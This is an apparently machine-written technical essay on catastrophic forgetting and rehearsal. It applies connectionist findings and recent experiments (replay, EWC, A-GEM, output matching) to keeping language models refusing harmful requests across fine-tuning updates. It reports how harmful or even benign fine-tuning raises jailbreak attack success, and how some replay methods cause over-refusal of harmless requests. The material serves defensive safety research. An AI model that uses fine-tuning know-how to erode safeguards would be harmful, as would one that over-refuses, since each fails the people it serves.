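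These results make it very likely that something useful survives, but they do not prove that it is the original alignment training. Refusing is easy to learn because, unlike an invented birthday, one refusal is a good guide to others, so the model may have learned some of it afresh. After training on the single refusal, all three models in *Safety at One Shot* had lower attack success rates than they had at the start, so the training did more than restore old behaviour. A proper savings test would also need to measure how many examples it takes to teach refusal to a comparable model that has never had alignment training.

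The same doubt applies to evidence from fixing the first words of a reply. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, starting each reply with an apology cut the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent without changing any weights. But Qi, Panda and colleagues found an even larger effect in base models, which had no alignment training to recover. Measurements of internal activity are more persuasive because they show that the fine-tuned model still produces a refusal signal, which a stronger signal to comply overrides.

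Refusals can also return while other losses remain. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on 5,000 examples lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.1 to 27.6 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Restoring the model's refusals would have looked like a complete repair from the attack success rate alone, but it raised the MMLU score by only half a point.

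Whether other values would return as easily is also uncertain. A stock refusal fits almost any harmful request, whereas honesty requires a different answer in every conversation, so ten examples might restore much less of it. Even for refusals, *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes recovery as harder for models that had originally refused everything. The paper's method repaired selected weights instead of retraining, and for these models it had to identify a larger share of those weights to restore a perfect score.

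### Pretraining as the earlier lesson

Alignment training comes after pretraining and partly covers up what the model learned there. If overwritten refusals can return after a few examples, so can the dispositions that refusal training suppressed. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that models have a tendency, which it calls elasticity, to revert to their pretrained behaviour.

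Their first experiment divided a round of supervised fine-tuning into three parts and saved the model after each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235 for Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

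Their second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models, and in versions of one small model with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues explain this with a theory of data compression, in which further training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

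size of pretraining data × change in fit ≈ size of alignment data × change in fit

They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts this account and extends it by proposing that individual examples with large gradients do the most to trigger the reversion.

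The experiments are more convincing than the theory, because the theorem assumes that one model compresses all the datasets together, so their order makes no difference. Order is central to catastrophic interference. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two equally large sets of sums, one after the other, and it lost the first because training on that set had stopped.

The first experiment also has a simpler explanation. The later version of the model was trained from the earlier one, so training it on the earlier answers was relearning, which savings alone would make easier. Going back one step within fine-tuning also did not return the model to its pretrained state. In the second experiment, the delta rule explains part of the faster decline, since a model with more safety training makes larger errors on unsafe examples, so its updates are larger. The rule does not explain why those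 models ended up worse, and that result remains the best evidence for something like elasticity.

The spring comparison can also mislead because a stretched spring pulls back by itself, while a model's weights stay where they are until someone trains it again, and fine-tuning data need not push the model back towards what it learned in pretraining. "Easy to relearn" therefore describes the evidence better than "tends to revert". It also fits the results on repair, because a single refusal could hardly overcome an overwhelming pull from pretraining. A model that has learned both to comply and to refuse may be more like the rats that learned both intervals, and change quickly towards whichever behaviour it was last trained on.

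### Repairing and testing an updated model

If refusals are usually hidden rather than erased, a developer can keep a small set of refusal examples and retrain on them after each update. Zhang and colleagues' repair took one or two minutes of computing time and barely affected performance on the new task. The repaired model still needs testing for over-refusal.

The amount of data needed for repair is worth recording. Suppose three successive updates each raise the attack success rate to 40 percent, but restoring it to 2 percent takes 10 examples after the first, 15 after the second and 60 after the third. The behavioural scores would be identical each time, but the growing number of examples needed would suggest that the earlier training is gradually being erased. The developer might then return to an older copy of the model instead of repairing the latest one.

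Passing a safety test is limited evidence for the same reason. If a model refuses all 330 requests in a test, the result shows only how it responds to those requests with its current weights. Networks A and B both scored zero on the old list, but one could relearn it four times as fast. Similarly, a model may show no sign of a disposition that a few examples, or harmless fine-tuning on another subject, would bring back.

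To test whether an old disposition is gone, a developer could train a copy of the model on a few examples of the disposition and compare how quickly it returns with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. If the disposition came from pretraining, this comparison is hard to make because the developer would have to pretrain another model without the relevant text. Fast relearning would show that the disposition was still there, but slow relearning would be weaker evidence that it had gone, because different examples or a different training method might still recover it.

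## Rehearsing old material alongside new

A developer can often repair the damage from an update afterwards with a few examples, but it may be better to prevent it by training on some old material during the update. Connectionist researchers called this rehearsal, and machine learning researchers usually call it replay. It changes the mix of training examples but leaves the network and the learning rule the same.

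### Why alternating lessons works

In the earlier example, a single output unit had to learn to give 1 for the input (1, 1, 0) and −1 for the input (0, 1, 1). Learning these one after the other left the weights at (0.5, −0.25, −0.75), which give the right answer for the second input but only 0.25 for the first. The weights (1, 0, −1) would have given the right answer for both.

Suppose the network now returns to the first lesson. The error is 0.75, so with ε at 0.5 one step adds 0.375 to each of the first two weights and makes the first output correct again. This moves the second output from −1 to −0.625. Another step on the second lesson corrects that but lowers the first output to 0.8125, leaving an error of about 0.19, down from 0.75. The table shows the state of the network at the end of each round, just after a step on the second lesson.

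| Round | Weights | First output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.875, −0.063, −0.938) | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 3 | (0.969, −0.016, −0.984) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each correction still damages the other lesson, but only half as much as it repairs its own, because the two inputs share one of their two active units. Each correction therefore halves the error, and a round of two leaves a quarter of it. The weights move steadily towards (1, 0, −1).

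Training on new material alone follows only the gradient of the new loss. Interleaved training also follows the gradient of the old loss, which is close to zero until the old output moves off its target. Rehearsing an item that the new training hasn't disturbed therefore barely changes the weights.

How quickly the error shrinks depends on how similar the inputs are. For two inputs of equal length, each round multiplies the error by the square of their overlap, on a scale where an input's overlap with itself is 1. An overlap of 0.5 brings the error below 1 percent of its starting value in four rounds, while an overlap of 0.9 takes 22. If the inputs are identical and the targets differ, no weights can fit both lessons, so the output alternates between the two targets forever.

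In a network with a hidden layer, rehearsal can also reduce the overlap between the hidden patterns for old and new items, because the network learns the items together. Murre found that backpropagation develops reasonably distinct hidden patterns for items it learns together, whereas the patterns for items in separate lists overlap almost at random.

### Which old items to rehearse

Training a network on all its old material alongside the new, as in the penguin simulation, protects what it has already learned but takes a lot of computation. Early researchers therefore looked for ways to protect that learning with less old material.

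Hetherington and Seidenberg trained their network on the addition facts in overlapping stages of ten passes each, gradually introducing new sets of sums while phasing out the old. The ones sums were no longer in training by the fifth stage, but the network still got twelve or thirteen of the thirteen right. When they instead continued training for 35 passes after the fourth stage, it still averaged 91 percent.

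Ratcliff instead put each new item in a small buffer with the items learned most recently. Murre compared this kind of scheme with one that drew the old items at random from everything learned so far. His network had to copy ten random patterns of eight numbers, and he scored its recall by the correlation between each pattern and the network's output. An untrained network already scored 0.86, because all the numbers were positive and any two such patterns are somewhat alike. After learning the ten patterns strictly one at a time, the network scored lower than an untrained one.

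Rehearsing only recent patterns helped a little. Even with four recent patterns, the most Murre tried, the result was hardly better than teaching the patterns in two separate blocks of five. Rehearsing three or four randomly chosen patterns with each new one greatly reduced the interference, with no more rehearsal in total. This is probably because random rehearsal can bring back any earlier pattern. When only recent patterns are rehearsed, each one is dropped for good after a few steps, and its later errors go uncorrected.

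Murre's lists were short, though, and a fixed number of rehearsals covers a smaller share of the list as it grows. If the network rehearses three old items with each new one, the chance that a particular old item is among them is one in three when it has learned nine items, and one in 33 when it has learned 99. A model that goes through many updates would have the same problem if the amount of rehearsal stayed fixed while the number of things to protect grew.

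Robins (1998), in *Solutions to the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem*, spread rehearsal over even more of the old material. His network learned to reproduce four measurements, such as petal length, for 30 irises of one species. It then learned 20 irises of a second species, one at a time. Without rehearsal, error on the original 30 jumped after one new flower and kept rising. In what he called sweep rehearsal, the network trained on each new flower alongside five old ones, chosen afresh for every pass. This preserved the original knowledge very well, although Robins did not retrain the network on the old flowers to any set standard.

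Robins concluded that rehearsal should cover many old items but need not repeat each one often. If learning a new flower takes 60 passes, rehearsing five old flowers per pass gives 300 rehearsals. Using the same five throughout would give each of them 60 rehearsals and the other 25 none. Most of those rehearsals would be wasted on flowers the network already got right, while its responses to the others drifted. Redrawing the five every pass would instead give each of the 30 flowers about ten rehearsals. Five was roughly 15 percent of the original set, which Robins found an acceptable compromise between the amount of rehearsal and performance, although a larger buffer always did better.

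Results with language models are less consistent. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the ten tasks of the Concept-1K benchmark in order, with and without a buffer of earlier examples, in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training | First task | Last task | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | New data only | 3.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
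| GPT-2 | With replay | 8.5 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | New data only | 11.8 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With replay | 14.0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that replay is less useful to Llama, the stronger model, because Llama learns transferable knowledge instead of memorizing. The scores on individual tasks allow a simpler explanation, a tradeoff between stability and plasticity. Replay helped both models on the oldest task and hurt them on the newest, and in Llama the two effects roughly cancelled out. But this tradeoff doesn't explain why replay left Llama slightly or clearly worse on all seven tasks of a second benchmark. The comparison between models is also weak, since Liu and colleagues changed all of GPT-2's weights but trained Llama through a low-rank adapter. All these tasks measure abilities, so whether replaying safety data preserves refusals needs to be tested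 separately.

### Rehearsal without the old data

Rehearsal requires the old material, and whoever trains a network later may not have it. A company that downloads an open model, for example, seldom gets the examples used in its alignment training. Robins also found it odd to keep every old item in a separate store, since that would seem to make the network's own memory redundant.

His answer, which he introduced in 1995, was pseudorehearsal. It has four steps:

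1. Before a new lesson, feed the trained network a set of random inputs.
2. Record the output for each one. The input and output together make a "pseudoitem".
3. Train the network on the new item mixed with some of these pseudoitems, using the recorded outputs as targets.
4. Make a new set of pseudoitems before the next lesson.

In the iris experiment, Robins generated 128 pseudoitems before each new flower and drew five of them at random for every pass. The network never trained on the original 30 flowers again, yet after the twentieth new flower its error on them was about 2 percent of the error without rehearsal and was rising only slowly.

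A trained network computes a function, and the training items are only some of the points on it. Pseudoitems are other points on the same function, so they can protect meaningful knowledge even though their inputs are meaningless. In the same way, someone who draws a smooth curve through 30 dots and then erases the dots can still read off the curve's height at other places. A new curve that passes through enough of those points must stay close to the old one, so it will also pass near the erased dots.

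Pseudorehearsal should fail when a network's outputs at random inputs have little to do with the items it learned, which may happen if the network has fitted its data with a jagged function. Robins therefore expected the method to work best in networks that generalize well.

Pseudoitems can also prevent a network from learning the new lesson. In the single-unit example, the weights after the first lesson were (0.5, 0.5, 0). Three pseudoitems made from the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would have the targets 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Only the old weights satisfy all three, and those weights give the wrong answer to the second lesson. The pseudoitems would preserve everything the network computes, including its output for (0, 1, 1), which it was never taught and which the new lesson has to change. Unlike a single linear unit, a network with hidden units can change its output near the new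 item and leave it alone elsewhere.

Random inputs may also be far from anything the network has been trained on. *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks* (Ans, Rousset and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to bring them closer. The network learns to reproduce its input as well as to give the right answer. To make a pseudoitem, the researchers feed in random noise, then feed the network's reproduction back in as the next input, and repeat this for several cycles. Each cycle pulls the pattern towards something the network has learned to reproduce. The final pattern and its output form the pseudoitem, which reflects the old knowledge much better than raw noise does.

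Ans and colleagues were mainly interested in sequences, such as the steps of baking a loaf of bread. They found that a network could preserve every sequence it had learned by rehearsing a large enough set of single, unordered steps. Each step paired an invented item and an invented context with the network's prediction of what came next. They also found that the more obvious extension, having the network produce and rehearse whole pseudo-sequences, "simply does not work".

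### Language models that write their own rehearsal data

A string of random words would be a poor pseudoinput for a language model because it is so different from the model's training text. But a language model, unlike Robins's network, can generate realistic inputs. It has learned which sequences of words are likely, so text sampled from it resembles its training data.

LAMOL, a method that Sun, Ho and Lee published in 2019, trains one model both to perform its tasks and to write examples of them. Before each new task, the model writes examples of the earlier ones, and it then trains on these together with the new data. Huang and colleagues published a method called self-synthesized rehearsal in 2024. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses one language model to generate synthetic examples and another to refine them and select the best for rehearsal.

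A developer could protect an aligned model in the same way by collecting its answers to a wide range of prompts just before an update and mixing them into the new data. The model already gives those answers high probability, so training on them should barely change it at first. They would start to correct the model only as the update pulled it away from its earlier behavior. This fits the finding that models forget less when they train on their own outputs.

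The choice of prompts would matter greatly. If one in a thousand of the prompts that a model writes for itself concerns something dangerous, a sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing none. Rehearsal might then preserve the model's ordinary answers, such as cooking advice, without preserving its refusals. A developer would therefore have to supply harmful requests deliberately and have the model generate only the answers.

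Pseudorehearsal also preserves whatever the model does now, good or bad. If the model wrongly refuses a tenth of harmless medical questions, training on its recorded answers will reinforce those refusals unless someone filters them out.

With repeated updates, each round of pseudorehearsal copies a network that is itself a slightly imperfect copy. If every round kept 98 percent of the model's original conduct and the losses compounded, about 82 percent would remain after ten rounds. Generating the answers from the originally released model would stop this drift, but it would also train the model against the improvements that later updates were meant to make. A sensible compromise is probably to use the original model for conduct that nobody intends to change and the latest one for the rest.

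### Rehearsing only what the new lesson threatens

Rehearsing every old example is wasteful if the new material interferes with only a few, even when plenty of old examples, real or synthetic, are available. McClelland and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the linear network that had learned about eight living things and then had to learn about a sparrowhawk. Focused training on the sparrowhawk had interfered badly with what the network had learned about the other birds, less with the fish, and not at all with the plants. The researchers therefore set the amount of rehearsal for each group by its similarity to the sparrowhawk, and compared this schedule with two others. The table gives the number of presentations per pass, and a fraction means one presentation at a proportionally lower learning rate.

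| Schedule | Sparrowhawk | Each of 2 birds | Each of 2 fish | Each of 4 plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full interleaving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Similarity-weighted | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

After the same number of passes, the similarity-weighted schedule gave virtually the same results as full interleaving, with 38 percent as many presentations. The network learned much more slowly under the uniform schedule, which used the same number of presentations as the similarity-weighted one. To tell the three birds apart, the network has to learn a new dimension, and only the birds contribute to it. The uniform schedule presented the birds an average of 0.53 times each per pass instead of once, so the new dimension took nearly twice as long to appear.

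The saving should grow with the amount of unrelated material the network has learned. If the network had also been trained on a hundred minerals that had nothing in common with birds, full interleaving would need 109 presentations per pass, while the similarity-weighted schedule would still need 3.4.

The advantage of rehearsing mainly related material depends on old knowledge dividing neatly into related and unrelated parts. McClelland and colleagues did not find a similar advantage with some other datasets and network designs, and they expect the benefit to depend on how the items overlap. If every item shares something with every other, a developer can safely leave out very little. Saxena and colleagues reported in 2022 that the approach works in deep, nonlinear networks that classify images, as well as in linear ones.

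Robins's advice to rehearse broadly is compatible with this, because all his items were irises. He had no unrelated group to leave out, like the plants in McClelland and colleagues' study. Together, the two results suggest rehearsing widely among the items that the new lesson affects and sparingly elsewhere.

For an aligned model, the examples most worth rehearsing are those that resemble the new data but call for a different response. If a company fine-tunes a model to answer students' chemistry questions, the most useful examples to rehearse are refusals to help make poisons or explosives. A refusal to write a threatening letter has less in common with the new data, so the fine-tuning is less likely to disrupt it. A standard set of refusals covering every kind of crime equally would put most of the effort into behaviour that was in less danger.

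However, subject matter is only a rough guide to similarity, because training on insecure code or harmless lists can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. A better method would be to rehearse the alignment examples whose gradients most strongly oppose those of the new data.

Leaving out apparently unrelated examples entirely would also be risky. McClelland and colleagues could leave them out because they had built the dataset and knew that a sparrowhawk shares nothing with an oak. Nobody has a list of which behaviours are unrelated in a language model, so a developer should keep a few examples from every area and test behaviour that seems unrelated to the update as well as the behaviour most obviously at risk.

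### Catastrophic remembering

Rehearsal can preserve every old item and still leave a network unable to tell old items from new ones. Sharkey and Sharkey called this problem catastrophic remembering in 1995. It probably affected Ratcliff's copying networks, where an accurate copy would no longer show that an item was familiar because the network could copy new items accurately too.

A linear network with two inputs and two outputs can learn to copy both (1, 0) and (0, 1) only by making each output equal to its own input. It will then copy (0.3, 0.7) just as accurately, although it was not trained on that pattern. This is perfect generalization if the task is to reproduce inputs, but it makes the network useless as a memory, because it reproduces new patterns as well as the ones it has learned and so can't distinguish between them.

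Larger networks can reach the same state after learning enough varied patterns, because copying the input works for all of them. The network would score perfectly on a test that used only old items, so the fault appears only when someone also tests it on items it has never learned.

Over-refusal in language models resembles the copying network's failure, though no experiment has shown that the two have the same cause. It could result from rehearsing many refusals, and a test made up only of harmful requests would miss it. The copying network cannot be trained on unfamiliar items without making them familiar, so training cannot directly teach it what it has not seen. Developers who rehearse refusals, however, can include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with proper answers, to teach the model when not to refuse.

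## Tests of rehearsal and other safeguards on aligned models

Researchers have tested rehearsal on aligned language models alongside several methods that restrict how the weights can change. Rehearsal has generally worked well, and a few hundred stored examples can keep a model refusing harmful requests through several updates. But in its simplest form, it can also make a model refuse most harmless requests that look dangerous.

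### How the methods work

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the new data, L_new. Most safeguards add a second term that penalizes some kind of departure from the aligned model.

**Experience replay** is plain rehearsal. The developer keeps a buffer of old requests with approved answers and trains on them alongside the new data:

L = L_new + β × (loss on the buffer's answers)

The number β sets how much the old material counts. To protect alignment, the buffer holds harmful requests paired with refusals, and often some harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

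**Dark experience replay**, introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), trains on the same requests with a different target. At each point in an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The developer records the aligned model's logits before the update and penalizes any change in them:

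L = L_new + α × average of (current logit − stored logit)²

This is close to Robins's pseudorehearsal, but uses real requests instead of random inputs. DER++ combines both penalties, because stored outputs can be biased and approved answers help correct them.

**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC) makes it costly to move the weights that matter most to the old behaviour:

L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

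Here wᵢ* is a weight's value in the aligned model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight. If F is 4 for one weight and 0.01 for another, moving the first adds 400 times as much to the penalty as moving the second by the same amount.

**Learning without forgetting** (LwF) needs no old data. It runs the new training examples through both the aligned model and the one in training, and penalizes differences between them. Alssum and colleagues compared the models' final hidden states, h* and h:

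L = L_new + β × average of |h(x) − h*(x)|²

The average covers only the new examples, so the penalty protects the model's responses to harmful requests only indirectly, unless the new data include such requests.

**Gradient projection**, in a version called A-GEM, keeps a buffer but does not train on it directly. It computes the gradient g on the new data and the gradient g_old on the buffer. If the two conflict, so that their dot product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

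g′ = g − (g · g_old / |g_old|²) × g_old

With g = (3, −1) and g_old = (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). To a first approximation, a step along it leaves the old loss unchanged.

**Model merging** takes place after training. One method, MagMax, calculates how far each weight has moved from its pretrained value after alignment and again after fine-tuning. It keeps the larger of the two movements, scales it and adds it to the pretrained weight. If alignment moved a weight by 0.05 and fine-tuning then brought it back to within 0.01 of its pretrained value, MagMax keeps the 0.05 movement and scales it.

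### One update after alignment

For *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum and colleagues aligned a pretrained Llama-2-7B themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the model with a low-rank adapter on one of three tasks: 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming exercises. Methods with a buffer could store 250 or 500 safety examples, equal to 5 percent of the new data.

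The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three lists of harmful requests, and the score on the new task, both as percentages. Refresh learning is a form of replay that adds a brief unlearning step before each training step.

| Method | Maths ASR | Maths score | Reviews ASR | Reviews score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
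| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

The three methods with access to old safety examples gave the lowest attack success rates. EWC did worst, leaving the rate at 44.8 percent after maths training. In code training, it lowered the rate to 8.7 percent but cut the model's programming score by more than half.

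A weakness in EWC's formula may explain both results. The formula adds up a separate penalty for each weight and ignores how weights act together. Suppose the old loss is the square of the sum of 1,000 weight changes. If every weight rises by 0.001, the sum is 1 and the loss rises by 1, but adding up the effects of the individual changes predicts a rise of only 0.001. If half the weights rise by 0.001 and half fall by 0.001, the loss does not change, yet the penalty is the same. EWC can therefore permit harmful combinations of changes and block harmless ones.

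LwF did surprisingly well given that it used no safety examples during the update. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting depends on how much a model's outputs change on the new task.

The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the new data with harmful requests and compliant answers. Without a safeguard, attack success rates rose to between 76.7 and 86.9 percent. Dark experience replay kept them between 1.7 and 5.9 percent, slightly better than the 5.8 to 7.2 percent from mixing refusals into the training data. With A-GEM, they rose to between 6.8 and 16.6 percent. One likely reason is that A-GEM only blocks steps that would increase the buffer loss, whereas replay also moves the model back toward its earlier behavior after it has drifted.

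When the harmful share of the maths data rose to 30 percent, dark experience replay held the attack success rate to 4.8 percent. LwF failed abruptly, with a rate of 55.6 percent at a harmful share of 20 percent and 59.9 percent at 30 percent. Its result at 10 percent may be a reporting error, because the attack success rates for all three tasks are identical to those for clean data.

A small buffer of safety examples was enough in the maths runs with 10 percent harmful data. Under dark experience replay, reducing the buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent, even though the data contained about 500 harmful examples. But a small buffer does not always work. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), two comparison models had attack success rates above 75 percent even when about 30 of their original fine-tuning examples were mixed into the attacker's data.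 A model whose pretraining had included regular reflections on safety kept a low rate under the same treatment.

Over-refusal was also higher with replay. In the runs with 10 percent harmful data, models trained with dark experience replay refused 8.9 to 16.1 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.4 to 3.0 percent with LwF. The comparison omits the aligned model before fine-tuning, so replay may have raised the over-refusal rate or only preserved it.

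### Three updates in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied what happens over several updates. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, both already tuned to follow instructions, on code, German summaries and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. After each task they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. They tried all six task orders and measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests.

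Before any of this training, Mistral complied with 52.1 percent of the requests and Llama with 5.8 percent. The table shows the rates after each update without replay.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, 1st | Mistral, 2nd | Mistral, 3rd | Llama, 1st | Llama, 2nd | Llama, 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
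| Summaries, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Average | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

Every sequence ended with a higher rate than the starting model's. On average, the first update caused most of the increase, and Mistral's third update slightly reduced the rate.

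The final rate depended heavily on the last task. It averaged 75.4 percent for Mistral and 47.7 percent for Llama when science questions came last, and 62.5 and 22.1 percent when code came last. In all four sequences that ended with code, the final update lowered the rate from its level after the second task. Code contains no refusals to learn from, so this drop fits the evidence that fine-tuning often hides refusals without erasing them. Models fresh from code training may instead have given less usable answers to harmful requests.

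The science questions also show that a dataset's effect depends on what came before it. They raised Llama's rate only to 10.4 percent when they came first, but the rate ended far higher in the sequences where they came last. A developer who tests a dataset only on a freshly aligned model could therefore underestimate the harm it would do to a model that has already been updated several times.

This erosion can occur even when every update is on the same task. When the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them in turn, the attack success rate rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 points for Llama. A single update on 5,000 code examples, with the same total number of training steps, raised the rates by 7.1 and 24.6 points. Splitting the training therefore did more damage to Mistral but not to Llama. Each model had only one such run, so this is weak evidence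 about whether many small updates are worse than one large one.

### Supervised replay and output matching

To find out which part of replay protects a model, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado switched its two training signals on and off. Their loss was

L = L_new + β × (loss on the buffer's answers) + α × (squared difference from the stored logits)

The method is experience replay (supervised replay) when β is 1 and α is 0, and dark experience replay (output matching) when β is 0 and α is 1. The buffer held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, and the stored logits came from the starting model.

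The next table gives averages, in percent, over three of the six orders. The researchers measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and a harder set from OR-Bench whose requests look more dangerous.

| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral XSTest | Mistral OR-Bench | Llama ASR | Llama XSTest | Llama OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
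| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Supervised replay clearly lowered attack success the most, but it also raised Mistral's refusals on the harder set of harmless requests from 13.0 to 66.4 percent. Output matching kept both Mistral and Llama close to their original refusal rates. Without replay, Llama's refusals of harmless requests fell from 72.4 to 11.1 percent, so ordinary fine-tuning made it more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests.

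Supervised replay and output matching train the model towards different refusal probabilities. Suppose the starting model begins a refusal with probability 0.7 on some harmful request. Supervised replay pushes this probability towards 1, where its loss is lowest. Output matching has no error to correct at 0.7, so it raises the probability if the new task lowers it to 0.4, and lowers it if something else raises it to 0.9.

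Supervised replay changed Mistral this much even though the starting model already refused every harmful request in the buffer. The target refusals came from a public dataset, not from the model, so from the start it had their wording to learn. It also trained on each refusal nine times, in three passes for each of three tasks.

The buffer's 150 helpful answers did not prevent this, perhaps because the researchers chose harmful requests that were plain and harmless ones that imitated the elaborate style of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A model could partly fit both sets by refusing plain requests that sound alarming and answering elaborate ones. It would then wrongly refuse a plain question such as how to kill a computer process. The experiments did not test this explanation.

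Like pseudorehearsal, output matching preserves a model's faults along with its good behaviour. After output matching, Mistral still complied with 46.7 percent of harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harder harmless ones. The method did so well for Alssum and colleagues partly because their model had just had extensive refusal training, so its stored outputs were worth preserving.

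For Mistral, combining supervised replay with output matching gave results between those of the two methods used separately. Supervised replay lowered the attack success rate by 68.6 points on its own, but by only 39.6 points when added to output matching. For Llama, the combination was close to the best of both, with few harmful answers and less over-refusal than supervised replay alone. With the combination, the final attack success rate across all six orders averaged 7.4 percent for Mistral and 1.1 percent for Llama.

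None of these differences showed up in the models' new skills. Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions, so a customer who tested only the task they had paid for would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

### The mix and quality of the buffer

Adding more harmless requests to the buffer reduces over-refusal but makes the model somewhat less safe. In two of the Mistral sequences that used both signals, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cut the share of harmful requests in the buffer from 70 to 50 percent. Over-refusal on the harder set fell from 58.8 to 48.0 percent in the first sequence and from 64.6 to 50.0 percent in the second. The attack success rate rose from 8.3 to 13.8 percent in the first and from 6.7 to 7.9 percent in the second.

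*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off in safety training. Adding one harmless request written like a jailbreak for each harmful request cut an 8-billion-weight model's refusals of such harmless requests from 74–84 percent to 30–51 percent. It also raised the success rate of attacks on the model by 3.0 or 4.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had chosen the harmful requests.

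The quality of the examples also matters. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety data into maths training and found that larger amounts from the public BeaverTails collection made models less safe, possibly because its examples were noisy. A few examples from Aegis, another collection, sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests that a narrow set of examples can teach a model local patterns of risk instead of a general boundary.

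### Why the refusal direction is a poor test of safety

Testing behaviour after every update takes time, so a developer might prefer to monitor something inside the model. An obvious candidate is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones:

r = (average activity on harmful requests) − (average activity on harmless requests)

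Earlier work found that removing this direction from a model's activity nearly eliminates refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse. If an update leaves the direction intact, the model might still refuse as it did before.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between each updated model's refusal direction and that of the starting model. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

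| Training | Mistral similarity | Mistral ASR (%) | Llama similarity | Llama ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6 | 0.891 | 38.3 |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0 | 0.827 | 1.2 |
| Output matching | 0.976 | 46.7 | 0.995 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1 | 0.992 | 1.4 |

For Mistral, training without replay and training with supervised replay rotated the direction by almost the same amount, but one produced the least safe model and the other the safest. The amount of rotation measures how much a model's representation of harmful requests has changed, but not whether the change made the model safer.

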